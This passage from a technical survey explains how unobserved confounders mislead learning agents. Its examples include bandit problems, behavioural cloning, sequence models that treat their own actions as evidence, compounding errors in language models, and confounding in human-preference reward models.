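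In these records, A opens the door 77% of the times the person presses it, and B 80%. A learner that trusted these rates would choose B, which would work only 40% of the time. With unlimited records, the bounds on each button's success rate are 0.54 to 0.84 for A and 0.24 to 0.94 for B. Suppose the learner then presses each button 10 times and each opens the door five times. The estimate for B stays at 0.5, but 0.5 for A is incompatible with the records, so the model raises it to 0.54. The learner now slightly favours A, which is correct, although the evidence is still weak.

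Gasse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited records, the fitted model always satisfies bounds of this kind, including over several steps. They object that Zhang and Bareinboim's method ignores sampling error in the bounds. Their own method weights each data set by its size when fitting the model.

In simulations of the door, and of a 50-step puzzle in which an agent must avoid a hidden tiger, they combined 512 recorded samples with varying numbers of trials. The joint model learned faster than one fitted to the trials alone or one that pooled the data naively. It also did at least as well as both alternatives in further tests where the other agent acted perfectly, badly or at random. However, both problems are tiny. In a larger one, the analyst must allow for enough hidden states, and the fitting algorithm may settle on a poor solution because such models are hard to fit.

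### When the agent's own intention is informative

Enough of both kinds of data can also reveal how much the other agent knows. In the door example, A works 60% of the time in trials. In the records, the person pressed A and the door opened on 54% of occasions, and the person pressed B on 30%, whether or not it opened. Let q be the chance that A would have worked when the person pressed B. Then 0.54 + 0.30q = 0.60, so q = 0.2, and A is a much worse choice than usual when this person wants to press B. If the colour-blind learner could ask the person which button to press and follow the advice, it would open the door 78% of the time.

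Sometimes the informed person and the learner are the same. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a casino whose slot machines exploit gamblers' habits. The machine a gambler is inclined to play depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The gambler doesn't notice these influences, but the machines detect them and adjust their payouts. Suppose the four situations in the table are equally common.

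| Gambler | Machines | Gambler's natural choice | Chance that machine 1 pays | Chance that machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigned gamblers to machines at random would find that each machine pays 30% of the time. An ordinary bandit algorithm would also estimate 30% for both machines, so it would favour neither. But a gambler who notices an inclination towards one machine and plays the other wins 45% of the time.

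Randomising removes the bias but also discards the information in the inclination. The remedy is to treat the intended action as part of the state. For each intention i, the learner looks for the action x with the highest value of

E[Y_x | intention = i]

To estimate the average reward from action x in situations where it was about to take action i, the learner records its intention before each round and then chooses the action at random.

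With two actions, existing observational and randomised data may be enough to calculate the expected reward of each action under each intention. In the casino, gamblers are inclined towards machine 1 half the time, and when they then play it they win 15% of the time. When machine 1 is assigned at random, gamblers win 30% of the time. Gamblers inclined towards machine 2 must therefore win on machine 1 (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 45% of the time. With three or more actions, this calculation gives only an average over the other intentions, so the learner needs trials that record the intention.

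Gasse and colleagues note that the records are free of confounding once they include the intention. But the recorded action always matches the intention, so the records don't cover what happens when gamblers act against it.

The same idea helps in the inventory shop, where the manager's order reveals whether the operating error has occurred. An owner who asked for the manager's order each morning and did the opposite would make a profit on 90% of days, compared with 82% for the best policy based on inventory alone. A hospital could ask doctors to enter their intended treatment before software makes a recommendation. This would work only if the doctors' intentions kept the same meaning, and that meaning might change once they knew how the software used their answers.

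An agent's intention gives it no useful information if it already conditions on everything that influences the intention. The method is useful when the decision depends partly on information that isn't in the log, such as a doctor's impression of a patient or readings from an older controller's own sensors.

### What experiments leave open

An agent can use its intentions to answer some counterfactual questions, but not most. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of one it can't answer, which is whether hard braking prevented a particular accident. A court deciding who was to blame may need that answer, but a learner usually doesn't if it only needs a good policy.

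Experimental results also apply only to the environment in which the learner ran the experiments. Using them in a new place or a later year requires assuming which mechanisms stay the same, as does using records from another hospital.

Some actions are too harmful or expensive to try. Nobody can ethically assign people to smoke, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite a median cost of $41,117 per patient for clinical trials of drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016. At one patient per trial, the nine trials needed to distinguish the favourable environment from the unfavourable one would cost about $370,000. If the two success rates were 51% and 49%, the 5,800 trials needed would cost about $240 million.

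## Imitators and sequence models trained on confounded records

When experiments are too costly, a learner can instead imitate a demonstrator whose choices are in the log, apparently without needing the transition or reward function. But if the demonstrator responded to something unrecorded, the imitator may behave differently in the cases that matter.

### Copying a demonstrator who saw more

In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, the learner estimates how often the demonstrator took each action in each recorded state, then samples its own actions with the same frequencies. In the earlier example of the door with two buttons, the person who sees the light opens the door 78% of the time. A colour-blind clone presses button A 70% of the time, as the person did, but its presses no longer depend on the light. It opens the door 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time.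 Always pressing A would open it 60% of the time.

Copying still does better than relying on the recorded success rates, which favour the button that works only 40% of the time. Azizi, Boeken and colleagues warn in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* that a naive learner can do arbitrarily worse than the policies that generated its data.

A clone can also outperform its demonstrator when the hidden variable led the demonstrator to choose badly, as in the clinic where choosing treatments at random, in the same proportions the physicians used, would cure more patients than the physicians did.

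### When a copy matches the demonstrator

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a graphical test for whether copying preserves the demonstrator's performance. A set of variables passes the test, called the π-backdoor criterion, if the imitator can see all of them when it acts and they block every path between the action X and the reward Y that remains after the arrows leaving X are deleted from the causal graph. If such a set C exists, an imitator that copies P(x | c) gets the same distribution of rewards as the demonstrator in every model with that graph. If none exists, no method of computing a policy from the records can guarantee this for every such model.

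In one example where imitation fails, drones film motorway traffic. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see. The light affects both the driver's action X and its reward Y, so it opens a path X ← light → Y that the imitator can't block. In a toy version, the light is on half the time in every traffic situation, and the driver always chooses correctly and earns 1. The imitator accelerates half the time in every situation and earns 0.5 on average. No other policy that ignores the light can do better here, so the imitator's whole loss comes from not observing the light.

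The test passes if the light has no direct effect on the reward, as when the reward is a fuel score that depends only on traffic and acceleration. Drivers still respond to the light, but conditioning on traffic blocks every remaining path. A clone that copies how often drivers accelerate in each traffic situation therefore reproduces everything the fuel score depends on.

Additional sensors can make imitation worse. In an experiment based on motorway recordings, Zhang and colleagues compared an imitator that used only the speed of the car in front with one that also used whether a car in the left lane was braking. The first reproduced the driver's reward distribution almost exactly, with a total absolute difference of 0.0018, compared with 0.29 for the second. The unseen tail light and the weather both affect the left-lane car's braking, and the weather also affects the reward, so conditioning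 on the braking opens a path between action and reward.

Imitation and identification are separate problems. A clone can match a demonstrator even if the reward was never recorded and nobody knows how well either performs. An effect can also be identifiable when the criterion for imitation fails. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden variable affects both action and reward, but the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate variable, so the front-door formula applies. The demonstrator earns 0.82 and a clone would earn 0.70, but the formula gives 0.82 for always taking action 0. When the criterion fails, the graph alone does not guarantee that imitation is possible, but a particular log may still contain enough to find a policy that matches the demonstrator.

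Later methods extend this work to longer tasks. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also allows for noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees, and uses earlier parts of each trajectory as instruments. This works only if the noise in those earlier parts has faded by the current step. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combines graphical adjustment with modern inverse reinforcement learning. On the paper's confounded long-horizon tasks, the new methods sometimes beat the expert, while every imitator that ignored the causal structure failed to learn meaningful behaviour. Both approaches need assumptions about the hidden variables, and those assumptions must come from outside the recordings.

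### A model that reads its own actions as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model predicts the next word. If it is trained on recorded decisions, it can imitate the demonstrator by sampling an action from its prediction of what the demonstrator would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this imitation can fail even if every prediction about the demonstrator is correct.

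One of two slot machines pays out on 60% of plays and the other on 40%. A coin toss before each session determines θ, the index of the better machine. The demonstrators know the result and play the better machine 90% of the time. The records show their plays and winnings but not the coin toss.

1. In the records, a play on machine 1 is strong evidence that θ = 1, because demonstrators choose it nine times as often when it is better. A good predictor learns this.
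2. When the model acts, it samples a machine from its prediction and adds the play to the history. Its first choice is machine 1 or machine 2 with equal probability.
3. Nothing in the history separates the model's plays from a demonstrator's, so the model updates its estimate of θ on its own choice. That choice was random and contains no information about the coin.
4. The false estimate then affects every later prediction, including the predictions that determine the model's next actions.

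If a is the play and o its result, the model computes the first of these two posteriors when it should compute the second:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which measures what a demonstrator's choice reveals. Suppose the model plays machine 1 and loses. The odds that machine 1 is better start at 1 to 1. Conditioning on the play multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the loss multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6, which gives 6 to 1. Treating the play as an intervention leaves out the factor of 9, so the odds become 2 to 3.

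| | Play treated as a demonstrator's | Play treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that machine 1 is better, after choosing it | 90% | 50% |
| The same, after the play loses | 86% | 40% |
| Chance of playing machine 1 next | 79% | 42% |
| Probability that machine 1 is better, after ten losing plays on it | More than 99.99999% | 1.7% |

The first column would be right if a demonstrator had made the plays. If someone who knows which machine is better keeps playing machine 1 despite ten losses, machine 1 is probably the better one. When the model makes the plays, they are not evidence of which machine is better, but the model still treats them as evidence and settles on the worse machine in nearly half of all sessions. The results of the plays help correct the mistake, but once the model is confident, each new play adds about 20 times as much false evidence as its result removes.

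Ortega and colleagues simulated a version with five machines, in which the demonstrator picks the best one 60% of the time. They show three runs of 20 plays for each method. With conditioning, the imitator found the best machine in one run and mostly repeated an early choice of a worse one in the other two. With interventions, it tried several machines in all three runs and then favoured the best. Three runs only illustrate the difference, which follows from the formulas.

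The second method amounts to Thompson sampling, an exploration strategy. The model draws a value of θ from its posterior and acts as a demonstrator who knew that value would. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the demonstrator's.

Some systems condition a model on a high final score and then take the actions it predicts, which can cause the same error. In the records, a high score may be evidence of favourable hidden conditions, but asking for a high score doesn't make those conditions more likely.

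The problem is small when the observations reveal the hidden cause. If a sign showed which machine was better, a play would add no information about θ, so the two posteriors would be equal.

### Why more demonstrations don't correct the error

Ortega and colleagues distinguish this self-delusion from ordinary confounding in observational data. A model can represent exactly how the coin, the demonstrators and the machines work and still make errors by conditioning on its own plays. Someone who has such a model can easily fix the error by dropping the factor P(a | θ). A model trained only on recorded plays and results has no separate estimate of that factor, so it faces both problems.

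The records also fit a twin, an alternative process with no hidden cause. In it, both machines start out the same, and playing one makes it more likely to pay in future. With the right probabilities, the twin produces the same distribution of plays and winnings as the demonstrators' sessions. A model that conditions on its own plays is correct for the twin, because its choices do improve the machine. As with the inventory shop's twin, more records can't rule this one out, but we can rule it out if we know that a coin toss set the machines' odds in advance.

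The problem can be solved if the demonstrator is still available. The model takes its own actions, and after each one the demonstrator, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done next. Training penalises the model for assigning that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching and prove that it leads to the intervention-based policy.

A fixed log can't replace the teacher. If the model plays machine 2 where the recorded demonstrator played machine 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with machine 2 doesn't help, because the coin toss in that recording may have had a different result. This problem remains even if the log contains every possible sequence of plays.

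### Language models and their own mistakes

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are its own actions, but both enter the same history as text. The hidden cause can be anything the original writers knew or intended, or the kind of writer they were. An abstract published by MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, uses the term predictor-policy incoherence for the second case, in which the model's implicit guess about which policy produced its past actions acts as a confounder.

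Suppose half the clerks in a set of records make mistakes in 1% of entries and the other half in 20%. A model that imitates a clerk drawn at random starts with an error rate of 10.5%. After its first mistake, the odds that the clerk is from the careless half rise to 20 to 1, and the error rate for the next entry rises to 19%. If the model treated the mistake as its own action, the rate would stay at 10.5%.

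*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then saw one word per turn and had to give a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

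To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, keeping the length of the history constant, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy over long histories, but size did not reduce the effect of errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a correct history, were less accurate after a faulty one.

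The hidden-cause argument predicts this decline, because the planted errors would suggest a careless writer. But the experiment does not test the argument, since a model that continues any pattern in its prompt would behave the same way, and there was no hidden cause that the researchers could vary.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models favor correct answers over likely continuations, or that the models may attend less to earlier turns because their old reasoning has been deleted. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found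 that a written counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. The counter only had to increase by one each turn, so the earlier failures depend partly on how much work each turn requires.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a passively trained model can learn how to find out what an action does, even if the passive records can't show this themselves.

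Their main environment has five variables, A to E, connected by a causal graph that changes in every episode. An expert first sets each variable in turn and watches the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses what it has learned to choose the best intervention. The learner clones the expert's behavior from recordings of these episodes. In training, D never affects E, even indirectly, but in the test episodes D is the strongest influence on E.

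The clone earned nearly the maximum reward in these tests. Its choices matched the optimal ones more often than those of simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value. In a second test with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the clone learned to experiment only on those five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

The clone learned a procedure for turning experimental results into actions. It used its own interventions during the test to find that D affects E in a new episode. It couldn't have learned this from the recordings because the link never appeared in them. When it could only observe, it did worse. This result doesn't conflict with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which limits what passive data can reveal about an environment.

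The result is also compatible with Ortega and colleagues' argument. Demonstrators are bad teachers when they already know the answer and the learner doesn't, but this expert didn't know the causal graph in advance. It chose its actions from the goal and the results so far, all of which the recordings contain. Given that history, its actions give no further information about the graph, so P(a | θ) cancels and the two posteriors agree. For the same reason, a model could safely copy slot-machine demonstrators who didn't know the result of the coin toss, tried each machine 20 times and then kept to the one that had paid more.

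Lampinen and colleagues point out that a passively trained model can still have interventional data, because the internet contains many scientific papers and accounts of debugging, and the experimental results they report are still interventional when a model reads them. They tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its task was to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples that used only two of these features. The model could generalise to the third only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

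Explanations can also resolve confounding. In another experiment, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations supplied information missing from the rewards, as an extra column does in a medical log. Mistaken explanations would presumably have led the agents to the wrong feature just as effectively.

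These studies use small causal graphs and allow few experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect more robust results from training that includes a model's own actions.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under many changes to its environment must have learned a causal model.

The diabetes charts can illustrate the proof. Suppose an agent predicts whether a patient will reach the sugar target and earns 1 for a correct prediction. A hospital then gives everyone the drug, and a separate accident makes a share p of patients miss the target. The true success rate would be 65% without the accident, so with it the rate is 0.65(1 − p). An optimal agent that knows about both changes will switch its prediction from "reach" to "miss" when this rate falls to 50%, at p = 0.23. An observer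 who sees the switch can then recover the interventional success rate by calculating 0.5 / (1 − 0.23) = 0.65, even if nobody can find that number inside the agent.

Richens and Everitt generalise this by changing every variable in turn. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the optimal decisions under all such changes determine the causal graph and its probabilities, as far as these affect the agent's reward. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

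This result assumes that the agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't see, and that its decisions don't affect the environment. The second assumption excludes Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be lifted, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up paper with this extension in its title. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can reach many different goals in a fixed environment. It also shows that an agent can be optimal for immediate rewards alone without learning the transition probabilities.

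These theorems don't solve the problem of confounding. If an agent trained on the diabetes charts used the recorded 80%, it would switch its prediction at p = 0.375, and for values of p between 0.23 and 0.375 it would predict success when failure was more likely. To be robust, it needs the 65% figure, which the charts don't determine. Richens and Everitt themselves note that if the training data don't identify the causal model, an agent can't learn it and so can't generalise in this way. Strong performance on cases that resemble the records is no evidence that an agent has met the theorem's conditions.

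Recent work on world models, learned simulators that predict what an agent will observe after each action, also suggests that the data matter more than the architecture. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models trained on matched data, with and without the correct causal graph. The graph did not reduce error in unfamiliar conditions when the full state was observable, but it helped when part of the state was hidden or the layout changed. Interventions in the training data helped models handle more agents, but the paper concludes that learning robust causal structure from correlated low-level sensors with few interventions is practically intractable. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) reports better counterfactual predictions after adding causal structure to a world model's internal variables, which otherwise often correspond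 poorly to the real causes.

### Reward models fitted to human preferences

Developers of language models often train a reward model on human choices between pairs of responses, then use it to train the language model. They usually assume that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that when the same people write the prompts and judge the responses, a hidden trait of those people can confound the data.

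In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. Suppose that experts and lay users are equally numerous, that experts write 80% of the specialised prompts, and that 80% of experts but only 30% of lay users prefer a technical answer to a plain one. The records for specialised prompts will then show a 70% preference for technical answers. If randomly chosen users judged the same responses, 55% would prefer the technical ones.

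The 70% is still correct for the people who currently write such prompts. The language model generates both responses from the prompt alone, so for a given prompt the user's expertise doesn't affect which responses appear. The estimate becomes wrong when the audience changes, for example when lay users start asking specialised questions. Confounded records likewise give a correct estimate of the behaviour policy's value as long as nobody changes the policy.

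Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when such a link breaks. They used a public dataset in which one group of prompts had judgements of helpfulness and another had judgements of harmlessness, and added synthetic labels for each group based on the other standard. They varied how often the prompt type matched the user's objective, which the reward models received as an input. When the two always matched in training, all three reward models were right on just under 55% of the mismatched test cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches. A model with separate outputs for the two objectives did better than a standard one, and training it to make the objective harder to predict from its internal features helped further.

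Because the models were given the objective, the near-chance result comes from missing coverage. No training example showed a helpfulness judgement of a harmlessness prompt. Real datasets usually omit the objective too, so they can have both missing coverage and an unobserved confounder. The proposed remedies are to ask users for their reasons, record more about the users, and assign prompts at random.

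Correlated features cause a related problem even without a hidden trait. In a second experiment, the true reward depended on a response's truthfulness and on how well it followed instructions. When these had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, accuracy was 67.8% on examples with a similar correlation and 59.7% on examples where the correlation was negative. Here more data could help in principle, because some responses were highly truthful but followed instructions poorly.

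*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the features that cause a preference from others, such as length and flattery, and lets only the first group determine the reward. The method improved language models trained on mathematical and dialogue tasks. It addresses misleading features of the responses but not hidden differences between the people who judge them. Li and colleagues argue that preference data also reflect moods, social norms and cultural context that no prompt fully records, and that robots trained on internet videos face a similar mismatch with the people they watch. They don't measure the size of either effect.
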